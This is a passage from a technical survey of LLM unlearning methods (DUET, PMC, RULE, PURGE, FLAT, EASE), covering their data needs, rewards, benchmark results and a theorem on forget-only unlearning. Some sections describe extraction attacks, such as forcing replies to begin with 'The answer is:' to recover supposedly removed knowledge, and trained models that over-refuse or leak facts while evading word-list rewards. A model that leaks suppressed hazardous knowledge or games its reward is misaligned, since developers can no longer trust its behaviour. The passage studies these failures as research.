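That does not show that the knowledge is gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) trained models to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, and even then a few steps of fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back. DUET's target is less ideal, because the frozen copy still has the knowledge and only acts as if it didn't.

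### What "only questions" leaves out

DUET's loss needs only questions as forget data. Some of the other requirements still apply, but to the instruction or to the work before and after training.

| Item | Needed in DUET's loss? | Where it may still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forget response | No | In the source of the questions, and in tests of forgetting |
| Refusal response for each question | No | As a single sentence in the instruction |
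| Description of the subject | Yes, in the instruction | Nowhere else |
| Frozen copy of the model | Yes | Nowhere else |
| Retain questions | Yes, without answers | With answers, in tests of utility |

The Harry Potter instruction contains no refusal sentence, but the one for WMDP-Cyber tells the model to reply "I cannot provide information about cybersecurity topics" to any question about security. This sentence is a refusal template, even though the loss never uses it as a target. LEAF-OPD's instructions also specify a refusal sentence, and *GONE* (2026) uses an instruction with a slot for the exact refusal. Such instructions therefore do little to reduce the number of refusal responses needed, because refusal training can also use one sentence for every question.

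Zhong and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, repeatedly revise their instructions, and they checked each version on validation questions. This may not always be necessary, since their final Harry Potter instruction is word for word the first sentence of the prompt that Thaker and colleagues published in 2024. Other designs need more than one instruction. *CUSE* (2026), which adapts the approach to models that take images and text, uses one for forget data and another for retain data.

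The questions came from the original forget data. A user would also need that data unless they knew the subject well enough to write questions themselves.

Correct answers also help a user choose the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.000001, DUET's forget score was 24.8, so much of the knowledge was still accessible. At 0.000003 the score was 6.1. At 0.000007 it was 2.8, but the score on retain questions had dropped to 52.8. A user has to find the middle value by testing, and scoring those tests with ROUGE-L requires a correct answer to compare with each reply. Counting refusals would not require correct answers, but SNAP showed that a model can refuse nearly every question and still keep its knowledge.

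Finally, DUET needs a model that recognises the subject and follows the instruction. Harry Potter and cybersecurity are easy to name, and the models in these tests could recognise both. If the instruction doesn't change the replies, as with Thaker and colleagues' one-line prompt on TOFU, the trained copy has almost nothing to learn from the frozen copy, however many questions the user provides.

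## Learning from the model's own sampled answers: PMC and reinforcement learning

DUET's training signal depends on an instruction that someone has to write. Partial Model Collapse (PMC) and several reinforcement-learning methods use a score instead. The model answers each forget question several times, a rule scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. In the simplest versions, the training examples contain no ground-truth answer or written refusal.

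This approach is useful when nobody knows what the right reply would be. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of text completion, where it is unclear how a model that had never seen a passage would continue it. Users of DPO would therefore struggle to write the preferred response. Scoring only requires comparing continuations the model has already produced.

### Model collapse

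PMC, which Scholten and colleagues introduced, exploits an effect that developers usually try to avoid. When each new version of a model trains on the previous version's output, the output gradually loses its variety.

Suppose a model outputs "Western" 10% of the time when asked for a genre, and we fit a new model to ten of its answers. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten is "Western", in which case the new model never gives that answer. If we keep fitting each new model only to answers from the one before, no later model can recover the lost answer. Eventually only one answer is left, which is called model collapse.

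For unlearning, the collapse has to be partial. Scholten and colleagues start with a simple distribution over categories and, in every round, add fixed examples of the categories they want to keep. They prove that the probability of every other category falls to zero. They attribute this mainly to sampling error, but dilution by the fixed examples alone is enough to cause it. If each round combines 100 generated examples with 100 fixed ones, the expected share of an unwanted category halves each round.

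For a language model, someone would have to write acceptable replies to the forget questions to serve as the fixed examples. PMC avoids this by selecting from the model's own replies.

### One round of PMC

1. Before training, record the model's answer to each forget question when it always picks the most likely next token.
2. Ask the current model a forget question several times. Scholten and colleagues used up to 20 replies per question.
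3. Give each reply a reward of 1 minus its ROUGE-L overlap with the recorded answer, so that a reply with no words in common scores 1.
4. Choose one reply at random, with better odds for higher rewards.
5. Train the model on the question and the chosen reply, and on question-answer pairs from the retain set.

The odds in step 4 come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences:

P(choose reply i) = e^(r_i/τ) / (sum over all sampled replies j of e^(r_j/τ))

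Here r_i is the reward of reply i, and the constant τ sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards. Suppose the recorded answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and the model gives three replies. The rewards below use ROUGE-L recall.

| Sampled reply | Reward | Chance at τ = 1 | Chance at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance." | 0.2 | 21% | 2% |
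| "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical novels." | 0.6 | 32% | 12% |
| "No details are available." | 1.0 | 47% | 87% |

The second reply reveals the genre, yet its reward is three times that of the first, which names the wrong genre. The third reply gets the highest reward only because it shares no words with the recorded answer.

In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues skipped the random choice and always took the reply with the highest reward, which is what the formula gives as τ approaches 0. If several replies tied, they took the one the model produced first.

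With ŷ for the chosen reply, the loss is:

L_PMC(θ) = −average over D_f of log p(ŷ | x_f; θ) − λ × average over D_r of log p(y_r | x_r; θ)

The first term is the refusal training loss with ŷ in place of the written refusal y_e. Refusal training uses the same text in every pass, but PMC samples new replies from the current model each time, so it trains on text that the model was already fairly likely to write.

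### When the reward converges

Scholten and colleagues prove that the expected reward for every forget question rises to its maximum and that the reward's variation falls to zero. The proof assumes that the original model gives some maximum-reward reply a probability above zero, and that each new model fits its training distribution perfectly, without sampling error.

An idealised example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose the model produces a maximum-reward reply once in 1,000 attempts, and training always uses the best of ten replies. The chance that at least one of the ten has the maximum reward is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the next model perfectly matches the distribution of these selected replies, it produces maximum-reward replies about 1% of the time. The figure rises to 9.5% after the second round, 63% after the third and over 99.9% after the fourth. If the starting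 probability were zero, it would stay at zero in every round.

Formally, language models almost always meet this condition because they give every reply some probability, however small. In practice, the reply also has to turn up among the samples. The small model Phi-1.5 needed at least ten replies per question to reach the maximum reward, and with ten it did so only in the eighth pass through the data. With fewer replies, it settled on answers that still overlapped with its original ones. More varied sampling improved forgetting, but too much variety reduced utility.

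The second condition rules out the sampling error that causes ordinary model collapse, so the proof depends on selection alone. In practice, ordinary collapse also seems to contribute. With one reply per question, and so no selection, Llama-3.2-3B still collapsed on the forget questions, though later in training.

### PMC on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues unlearned 10% of TOFU from Phi-1.5, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared PMC with GA (with and without a retain loss), NPO, SimNPO, DPO and refusal training, and tried 100 settings for each method. They ran each setting with five random seeds, except on Gemma, where they ran it once and left out NPO and DPO to limit compute.

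On all three models, PMC achieved better combinations of forgetting and utility than any other method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 60.4% to 59.2% for Llama and from 71.5% to 69.3% for Gemma. Phi-1.5 lost more on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, falling from 76.2% to 68.9%. The starting figures are for models that had not yet learned TOFU, so learning its invented authors may have caused part of the loss.

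The forgetting results are less convincing because the researchers measured forgetting by ROUGE-L overlap with the true answers. Before unlearning, the models' own answers had an overlap of 0.92 to 0.99 with the true answers, so PMC's training reward was nearly identical to the test score. None of the other methods trained on that score.

Some models ended up with useless replies. Scholten and colleagues report three common outcomes: invented facts, gibberish, and general refusals such as "There is no public information". Llama often ended its reply at once, leaving it empty. An invented fact is close to what a retrained model would give, unlike gibberish or an empty reply, but the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

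Attempts to extract the answers give better evidence of forgetting. For each question, Scholten and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama and kept the one closest to the true answer. With PMC, even the closest replies had almost no overlap with the true answer. They then forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:". PMC again leaked almost nothing, but refusal training, which had leaked little in the first test, now leaked a great deal. Refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins, so this weakness is to be expected. Starting each reply with the first few words of the true answer would have been a harder test than using this generic opening.

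### The recorded answer as a forget response

PMC is a query-only method because its users provide only questions as forget data. But its reward also needs a forget response, for which PMC uses the model's own answer, recorded in step 1. On TOFU, this was almost word for word the ground-truth answer. It is never used as a training target, which Scholten and colleagues count as a privacy advantage, but every reward depends on it.

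The substitution can fail if the recorded answer is wrong. Suppose the model's most likely answer about Carmen Montenegro was "Romance" and the correct genre was its second choice. PMC would then train it away from the wording of the wrong answer. The bare reply "Historical Fiction" shares no words with "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance", so it would earn the maximum reward. Training could make the true answer more likely, and the convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. The reward would rise as usual, so a user who didn't know the correct genre would see no sign of a problem. TOFU hardly tests this case, because the models had memorised nearly all the answers.

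Scholten and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no recorded answer. It compares the sampled replies and favours the one least like the rest. When they read Llama's resulting answers, the knowledge appeared to be gone, though they say a proper evaluation would need a judge. This reward has a similar weakness, since it may favour the correct reply if most of the others are wrong.

On plain documents, PMC needs the forget text itself. In a pilot with MUSE's news articles, Scholten and colleagues cut each forget sentence at random positions and had the model complete it. They kept only sentences that shared words with the answers to the test questions, which left 454 in the forget set. They drew no conclusions from the results.

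### Reinforcement learning and what it adds

PMC trains only on the chosen reply. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind most of the related methods, uses all the sampled replies. It converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four replies gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the rewarded reply has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes the tokens of the rewarded reply more likely and those of the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. When a low-scoring reply contains the secret, making it less likely resembles gradient ascent on a forget response that the model generated. If all four replies get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the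 question.

GRPO needs only prompts and a reward function, but the reward function may require a lot of data. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusals. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, which rewards replies that avoid listed words.

| Method | Written replies to train on | What the reward needs | Retain data in training |
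|---|---|---|---|
| PMC | None | The model's original answer to each forget question | Questions with answers |
| RULE | Refusals | Refusal patterns, the target's name, and original answers to nearby questions | Nearby questions |
| PURGE | None | A list of 50 terms for each target | None |

### RULE starts with written refusals

RULE first trains the model to refuse some of the forget questions, using refusals adapted from TOFU's "I don't know" wordings. It then applies reinforcement learning on forget questions and on nearby questions that the model should still answer. GPT-4o-mini writes the nearby questions by replacing the target's name, for example changing "Stephen King" to "J.K. Rowling".

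In the second stage, a reply to a forget question gets half the reward for matching a refusal pattern and half for naming the target, so the ideal reply says that the model doesn't know about Stephen King. A reply to a nearby question gets half for not refusing and half for being close enough to the original model's answer. RULE therefore needs no forget responses, but it isn't query-only because it needs written refusals.

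Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested it on Real World Knowledge Unlearning (RWKU), a benchmark with 200 famous people as targets and no forget documents. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Forget questions (lower is better) | Neighbouring questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO, no retain data | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| SimNPO, no retain data | 40.1 | 76.5 |
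| RULE, first stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE, both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE, second stage only | 71.4 | 85.2 |

Reinforcement learning achieved very little without the written refusals. An ordinary model hardly ever refuses to talk about Stephen King, so its sampled replies contained almost no refusals to reward. Replacing the first stage with an instruction to forget in the sampling prompt lowered the forget score only to 44.2. A model trained without the nearby questions refuses far too often.

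RULE's lead over NPO comes from ordinary questions. On questions designed to get around a refusal, RULE scored 38.3 and NPO 35.3, where lower is better. Methods that teach refusals also get better ROUGE-L scores, even if the model still has the knowledge.

ReRULE, a later version of RULE, uses the same refusals, nearby questions and reward, so the user provides the same data. It stores groups of replies with low rewards and trains on them again later (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Replay What Matters*). On the Harry Potter books, this raised the score for retained knowledge from 46.3 to 56.2 and added about 5% to the training time, but it brought no gain on TOFU. Low-reward replies to forget questions are those that failed to refuse, so the stored replies may contain the knowledge the user wants to remove.

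### PURGE needs a word list

To recognise forbidden content, PURGE uses a list that the researchers build for each target:

1. Ask the model the questions about the target that RWKU supplies for refusal training.
2. Give its answers to GPT-4, which extracts the names and concepts that describe the target.
3. Check the result by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive terms.

A reply earns 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), shows that Stephen King's list includes *The Shining* and *The Stand*. Such a list briefly summarizes what the model should forget. The paper also describes an extra filter in the first step, which keeps only questions where the model's answer agrees with a reference answer. With that filter, the user needs correct answers to build the list, although training never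 uses them.

The list is much shorter than the text that NPO trains on, but PURGE also removes much less knowledge. On RWKU's direct questions, it lowered Phi-3-mini's ROUGE-L recall from 0.52 to 0.42, while NPO lowered it to 0.26. PURGE damaged neighbouring knowledge less, with a score of 0.53 against NPO's 0.46. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses paraphrases and any concept that GPT-4 failed to extract. A reply about King's novel set in a haunted hotel could receive the full reward if it avoided the title and the other listed terms.

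The follow-up replaced the all-or-nothing reward with e^(−m/τ), where m is the number of forbidden terms in the reply. With τ = 2, a reply with one forbidden term gets 0.61 and a reply with four gets 0.14, whereas PURGE gives both 0. The model can therefore learn from a group even when every reply in it contains a forbidden term. This reward and another that gives central terms more weight reached similar forgetting up to three times faster, but both need the same list of forbidden terms as PURGE.

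*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes rewards more precise by assigning them to individual tokens, which requires someone to first extract the knowledge-bearing tokens from the forget data. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title earns −1, while words typical of a refusal earn +1. On retain examples the signs are reversed. This focuses the training on the fact itself, and Xu and colleagues report forgetting scores up to 30.5% better than the strongest earlier method.

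A second language model can replace the user's list of forbidden content. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), a judge model checks whether each reply is readable and whether it reveals the forbidden algorithm. The readability check discourages the gibberish that PMC sometimes produces. This method still needs a judge that can recognise the algorithm.

### What different rewards teach

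Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, compared four rewards, keeping the rest of the GRPO set-up the same. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to unlearn ten people from RWKU, one at a time. The first reward used PURGE's word list, and the second added a bonus for not refusing. The third came from a judge model, which gave full marks to useful replies about the surrounding topic that revealed nothing about the target. The fourth rewarded refusals.

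A different judge then labelled replies to held-out questions. The table shows the median percentage of replies with each label. A reply can have several labels, and "refuses or avoids" includes changing the subject.

| Model and reward | Useful on the broader topic | Leaks | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, word list | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| 1.5B, word list and bonus | 98 | 31 | 38 |
| 1.5B, judge | 99 | 3 | 61 |
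| 1.5B, refusal | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 7B, word list | 96 | 50 | 18 |
| 7B, word list and bonus | 98 | 37 | 46 |
| 7B, judge | 98 | 2 | 78 |
| 7B, refusal | 9 | 7 | 95 |

The same word list taught the small model to refuse and the large model to leak information without using the listed words. Only the judge's reward consistently produced useful replies with little leakage, though even these replies could be poor. One model, when asked which martial art Bruce Lee had created, received full marks for a general and partly inaccurate account of martial arts in film.

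Models also produced replies that earned the refusal reward without refusing. The reward relied on an automatic detector, which counted "This method is transformative" as a refusal to discuss Marlon Brando's acting.

RWKU's own scores did not reflect these differences. For the 3B model, a third of the word-list model's replies leaked information about the target, while the refusal model's median leak rate was zero. Yet the word list looked better on RWKU because it lowered the forget score by 0.32, compared with 0.26 for the refusal reward.

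### Good replies have to exist before training can reward them

The models in the table were first trained briefly on written replies in the ordinary way. Without this step, models trained with the judge's reward often failed to start learning. The 0.5B model started learning for five of the ten people, the 1.5B model for two, the 3B model for one and the 7B model for none. The larger models almost always answered the question directly, so every reply in a group earned a similarly low reward. Sampling 32 replies instead of 8 did not solve the problem in trials with the word-list reward on the 3B and 7B models.

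This is how the condition in PMC's theorem becomes an obstacle in practice. It affects PMC less because PMC's reward gives some credit for any change in wording, which is also why the trained model can end up producing gibberish. Training with a reward for a specific kind of reply may need examples of that reply to get started. RULE uses written refusals as its examples. Balbastre and colleagues had a language model write replies about neighbouring topics for about a tenth of the questions, and instructed it not to mention the target or refuse.

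## Retain data and reference models

Zhong and colleagues trained DUET on 1,319 tokens of Harry Potter questions and 914 tokens of general questions, which made up about two-fifths of the total. General questions are still needed when the forget set is small, because forget examples don't show which other behavior should stay the same.

### Two ways to protect other knowledge

Most methods that use a retain set add one of two losses. Cross-entropy on the retain set is ordinary training on the answers that the model should keep:

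L_CE(θ) = −average over D_r of log p(y_r | x_r; θ)

The other common safeguard is a KL penalty, which compares the model's predictions with those of the reference model:

L_KL(θ) = average over D_r, and over positions t in each text, of KL( p_ref(· | text up to t − 1) ‖ p(· | text up to t − 1; θ) )

Cross-entropy needs a correct answer to every retain question, because the model learns whatever answer it is trained on. The KL penalty needs a reference model and some text to run both models on. That text can be a question without an answer, and it can even contain mistakes. The two losses differ less in the data they need when the retain data is plain documents, because each document's own next tokens serve as the cross-entropy targets.

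Suppose the original model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and unlearning has shifted this to 50% each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 and keeps falling until the model answers "Canberra" 100% of the time. The KL penalty is 0.08 and falls to zero when the model returns to 70% and 30%. Cross-entropy can therefore teach the model something new, while the KL penalty preserves the original model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

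Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons* that developers often can't keep their training data because of storage costs and privacy concerns. Their method, NeuMuter, weakens about 1% of the neurons in certain parts of the network, choosing those most involved in recalling the forget text. To avoid neurons that the model needs for grammar and general knowledge, they use a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's output on "neighbour" texts. A small language model makes these texts by replacing random words in the forget text, so the method needs no retained training data or correct answers. But a neighbour text may still contain the private detail, and the penalty would then help keep that detail in the model.

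Cross-entropy and the KL penalty are both still standard. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) pairs GA and NPO with each. Zhang, Jin and colleagues made the clearest comparison when they introduced RULE, testing both on questions about famous people. The first two score columns show ROUGE-L. Naturalness is an automatic rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the replies to forget questions were.

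| Method | Forget questions (lower is better) | Neighbouring questions (higher is better) | Naturalness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 46.3 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 45.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 | 30.5 |
| SimNPO with cross-entropy | 47.0 | 79.5 | 31.0 |
| SimNPO with KL penalty | 41.5 | 77.1 | 36.9 |

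The safeguards preserved only one to three more points of neighbouring knowledge, and with GA, the KL penalty lowered the neighbouring score from 79.8 to 75.5. The safeguards also made forgetting worse by up to seven points. Their largest benefit was making NPO's replies to forget questions readable and helpful again.

### FLAT's comparison of retain data and reference models

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared FLAT with eight other methods on the items missing from Zhong and colleagues' table. Gradient difference adds cross-entropy on retain data to GA, while KL minimisation adds a KL penalty to GA. PO (preference optimisation) is refusal training with a retain loss. Mismatch trains on unrelated responses instead of refusals, and LLMU combines GA, a KL penalty and unrelated responses.

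| Method | Forget data | Retain data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | yes | no | no |
| Gradient difference | yes | yes | no |
| KL minimisation | yes | yes | yes |
| PO | yes | yes | no |
| Mismatch | yes | yes | no |
| DPO | yes | no | yes |
| NPO | yes | no | yes |
| LLMU | yes | yes | yes |
| FLAT | yes | no | no |

Every method has a "yes" for forget data, so the table doesn't show that FLAT and DPO need both an answer and a refusal for each question. The two published tables can therefore give opposite impressions of the same method. For example, DUET has the lightest requirements in Zhong and colleagues' table, but it would have a "yes" in all three columns here, like LLMU. PMC would need retain data. It wouldn't need a reference model during training because it records the original model's answers beforehand.

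Wang, Wei and colleagues give practical reasons for avoiding both retain data and reference models. Retain data may be unavailable, a reference model requires more computing resources during training, and someone has to decide how to mix forget and retain examples. They also argue that retain data can blur the boundary between what the model should keep and forget, because "different queries often elicit similar responses". For example, if the retain set includes another author who "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", the retain loss makes those words more likely, while the forget loss makes them less likely after a question about Carmen Montenegro. A reference model could have a similar effect, since it still has the knowledge that the model being trained should lose.

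A result from Zhong and colleagues seems to support this argument, but it probably has another cause. When they added a KL penalty to GA, the model scored 38.3 on 500 Harry Potter questions, barely below its original 40.0, whereas GA alone had reduced the score to zero. Their retain examples had nothing to do with Harry Potter, so similar answers are unlikely to explain the result. The penalty may have been too strong for GA to overcome.

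### Training without retain data

Zhong and colleagues' tests on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, show what can happen without a safeguard. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either test in the table.

| Method | Retain data | WMDP-Bio accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | none | 63.70 | 58.12 |
| GA | no | 24.65 | 25.25 |
| GA with KL penalty | yes | 62.77 | 57.29 |
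| RMU | no | 25.84 | 25.50 |
| RMU | yes | 31.89 | 57.18 |
| FLAT | no | 25.61 | 27.16 |

Without retain data, RMU lowered the model's scores on both tests to chance. Nothing in the loss then makes the model treat harmless text differently from forget text, so the low WMDP score is not evidence of selective forgetting. With retain data, RMU removed most of the model's biology knowledge and kept nearly all of its general knowledge.

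FLAT's loss has a lower limit, unlike GA's, but this did not prevent a similar collapse. On Harry Potter, FLAT without retain data did much less damage, with MMLU falling from 61.46 to 58.92. Zhong and colleagues used different models for the two subjects, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

DUET also depends on retain data, though less than RMU does. The next table shows its Harry Potter results with and without retain questions. In the third row, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary replaces DUET's usual loss on the retain questions.

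| Version | 500 forget questions (lower is better) | Retain questions (higher is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| DUET without retain questions | 4.52 | 69.31 | 55.17 |
| DUET with KL penalty | 6.16 | 69.54 | 57.53 |
| DUET with its usual loss | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |

Retain questions raised MMLU by about six points and made little difference to forgetting. DUET applies the same loss to forget and retain questions, so there is no separate retain term whose weight λ has to be chosen. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weaker result with the KL penalty to noise from unimportant tokens. They report only one version with this penalty, so a different weight for it might have worked better.

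### Which examples to keep

The ideal retain set would be all the training data that did not contribute to the unwanted knowledge. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out that nobody can identify this data for a large model. If the unwanted knowledge is about Stephen King, for example, a newspaper article about a film may have contributed to it. Researchers therefore use a sample or a substitute, and which data they choose can matter more than how much they use.

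For RULE, the substitute is a set of forget questions with the target's name replaced by another person's. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues used questions about a different forget target instead, the score for retained knowledge fell from 73.7 to 23.6. The forget score improved from 27.7 to 19.9, but the naturalness score dropped from 89.1 to 25.4, and the researchers say the model was close to refusing everything. The cause is unclear. The researchers call the replacements "unrelated rejection targets" but also say the model was supposed to retain the information in them. If training rewarded refusals on those questions, the collapse would be expected.

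*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* provides a cleaner test. It introduces EASE, a method that adjusts the original model's scores using two small assistant models, both trained partly on retain examples close to the forget set. The researchers chose 40 TOFU examples in three different ways and kept everything else the same.

| Choice of 40 retain examples | Model utility (higher is better) | ROUGE-L on retain questions (higher is better) |
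|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the forget set | 0.63 | 79.2 |
| Random | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| Least similar to the forget set | 0.14 | 3.3 |

These results are evidence against the claim that retain data blurs the boundary. Examples close to the boundary are the most likely to have similar answers, yet they were by far the most useful. However, EASE relies on these examples in an unusual way, so other methods may be less sensitive to the choice of retain data.

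Careful selection also reduces the amount of data needed. When Llama-3.2-1B unlearned 10% of TOFU, EASE used 400 retain examples and scored 0.62 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility. Several competing methods used all 3,600 retain examples and scored lower. GA and FLAT, which used none, scored 0.22 and 0.48.

### Why the forget set is not enough to match retraining

These experiments test particular methods, so a better method might still work without retain data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that any method whose only inputs are the trained model and the forget set cannot, in general, match the retraining target.

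Two training sets can produce the same model but different retraining targets. For example, a very simple learner might return the smallest number labelled positive.

| Training set | Trained model | Number to delete | Retraining target |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 9} | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| {3, 8, 9} | 3 | 3 | 8 |

In both cases the unlearning method receives the model 3 and the forget set {3}. If it returns 4, it is wrong for the second training set. If it returns 6, it is wrong for both. Choosing between 4 and 8 at random would still be wrong half the time. The missing information was in the numbers 4 and 8, which the learner discarded during training.

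The theorem compares an unlearning method's output with what the method would return if given the retrained model and nothing to delete. It measures the mismatch with the Rényi divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. This divergence must be at most ε for every training set and deletion request. The comparison allows for methods that add random noise to every output. The method must also leave a model almost unchanged when there is nothing to delete, because otherwise it could pass by always returning the same useless model.

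Suppose N training sets produce the same model, but their retraining targets are far apart after the same deletion. Let u bound the probability that the method moves a model by more than a distance r when there is nothing to delete, where r is less than half the gap between targets. If the learner itself involves no randomness, both of these must hold:

ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) × log(1 − u)

ε ≥ (1/γ) × log((N − 1)/N) − log u

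Here γ = (α − 1)/α, and α is a number above 1 that selects the version of the divergence. In the example, N is 2 and the targets are 4 apart, so r can be 1. With u = 0.01 and α = 2, the two lower limits are about 0.67 and 3.2, so ε must be at least 3.2. As u approaches zero, the second limit grows without bound.

The proof of the first inequality has four steps:

1. The method receives the same input for all N training sets, so its output has the same distribution each time.
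2. Each retraining target has its own region around it, and these regions don't overlap. Given that target and nothing to delete, the method's output would fall in its region with probability at least 1 − u.
3. If ε is small, the shared output distribution must resemble the distribution for every target, so it must give each region a substantial probability.
4. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, which sets a lower limit on ε.

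Other learners have the same problem. Retraining targets for the hard-margin support vector machine, a common classifier, can be arbitrarily far apart even when the request covers only one example. Radić and colleagues also prove that such cases exist for any learner that minimises its number of training errors, provided that a limited number of examples can identify each possible rule. They add enough copies of the examples for one rule to outnumber the few examples for another. The learner follows the first rule until the copies are deleted, then switches to the second.

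### How much the model would have to remember

A learner could avoid this problem by storing its training data in the model. Radić and colleagues calculate how much it would have to store. If S is the training set, M the trained model, and U₁ to U_K possible deletion requests with retraining targets W₁ to W_K, then roughly:

I(M; S) ≳ [sum over i from 1 to K of H(W_i | W₁, …, W_(i−1), U₁, …, U_i)] − K × err(α, ε)

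I(M; S) is the mutual information, which measures how much the model reveals about its training set. H is the uncertainty remaining about one retraining target when the earlier targets and the requests so far are known. Conditioning on these keeps the sum from counting the same information twice. The last term allows for approximate unlearning. The bound holds for any order of requests.

If a model learns the smallest number in the training set {3, 4, 9}, deleting 3 should change the result to 4, and deleting both 3 and 4 should change it to 9. The model would need to store all three numbers to handle both requests, but ordinary training keeps only the 3.

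The difference grows with the number of examples that may have to be deleted. Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples, spread over 1,024,000 possible positions in a way that suits the proof. The ordinary model then contains log₂(1,024,000/1,000) = 10 bits of information about them. A model that must support exact deletion of up to 100 examples needs at least 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits.

Radić and colleagues don't calculate such a bound for language models. Large models memorise a lot of their training data, and it is unknown whether an unlearning method could use that memorised data to work out the retraining target.

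### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem is about matching a retrained model, which is much harder than preventing an answer. In the example with numbers, a method that only has to stop returning 3 can return any other number. Radić and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss FLAT, and accept that weaker kinds of forgetting may need much less stored information.

The same answer applies to DUET and PMC, which aim to change the model's responses rather than predict what a retrained model would say. They also use some retain data, so they fall outside the theorem's strict setting, but a hundred general questions provide little information about how a model would discuss Harry Potter if it had never trained on the books.

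For FLAT, this defence conflicts with its paper's goal. Wang, Wei and colleagues define unlearning as making a model resemble one trained without the forget set. FLAT can change a model's answers without achieving that resemblance, so its results need to be judged separately on changed answers and on resemblance.

### What should replace the forgotten answer

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* keeps the harder goal of matching a model trained on the retained data alone. Its objection to FLAT's refusals also applies to suppression, which is correct only if that retrained model would hardly ever give the suppressed answer. Suppose someone asks a company to delete a biography of Carmen Montenegro, but a magazine review in the retain set also mentions her genre. The retrained model could learn the genre from the review.

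The paper also proves a minimum error for methods that suppress answers. If a retrained model would give a group of answers with total probability ρ, and the unlearned model gives them with at most a smaller probability α, the two models' answer distributions differ by at least ρ − α, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if a retrained model would guess a genre 95% of the time and the unlearned model refuses 95% of the time, the difference is at least 0.90.

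The proposed alternative is to correct the original probabilities. For a question q and a possible answer y:

log p_retain(y | q) = log p_original(y | q) − Δ(y, q)

Δ is the part of the answer's log-probability that comes from the forget set. Suppose the original model gives historical fiction a probability of 0.90, romance 0.06 and mystery 0.04, while a retrained model would give them 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28. Dividing the probability of historical fiction by 21 and rescaling all three to sum to 1 gives exactly the retrained model's values. Historical fiction becomes less likely but remains possible, and the model does not learn to refuse.

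This formula is true by definition, and calculating Δ exactly would require the retrained model. EASE estimates it with two assistants. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the most similar retain examples, and the compensation assistant learns only those retain examples. EASE subtracts the deletion assistant's logits from the original model's and adds back the compensation assistant's:

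z_EASE = z_original − β₁ × z_deletion + β₂ × z_compensation

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each correction. Training the assistants requires questions and answers from both the forget set and the retain set, so EASE needs far more data than DUET. EASE also leaves the original weights unchanged and applies the corrections whenever the model answers, so anyone with those weights can run the model without them.

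EASE comes close to the retraining target on TOFU. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred correct answers to wrong ones, then calculated the KL divergence between its scores and the retrained model's. With 5% of TOFU unlearned, the divergence was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD, an earlier method, and 0.268 for SimNPO. The uncertainty ranges for EASE and ULD overlap, so EASE's lead may be due to chance.

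They also wrote 232 questions, each about one author to forget and one to remember. On the parts about authors to forget, the ROUGE score was 0.282 for the retrained model, 0.245 for EASE and 0.310 for NPO. On the parts about authors to remember, it was 0.246 for the retrained model, 0.259 for EASE and 0.165 for NPO. EASE therefore suppressed the authors to forget slightly more than retraining did, while NPO lost much of what it should have said about the authors to remember.

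## Do methods that need less data forget as well?

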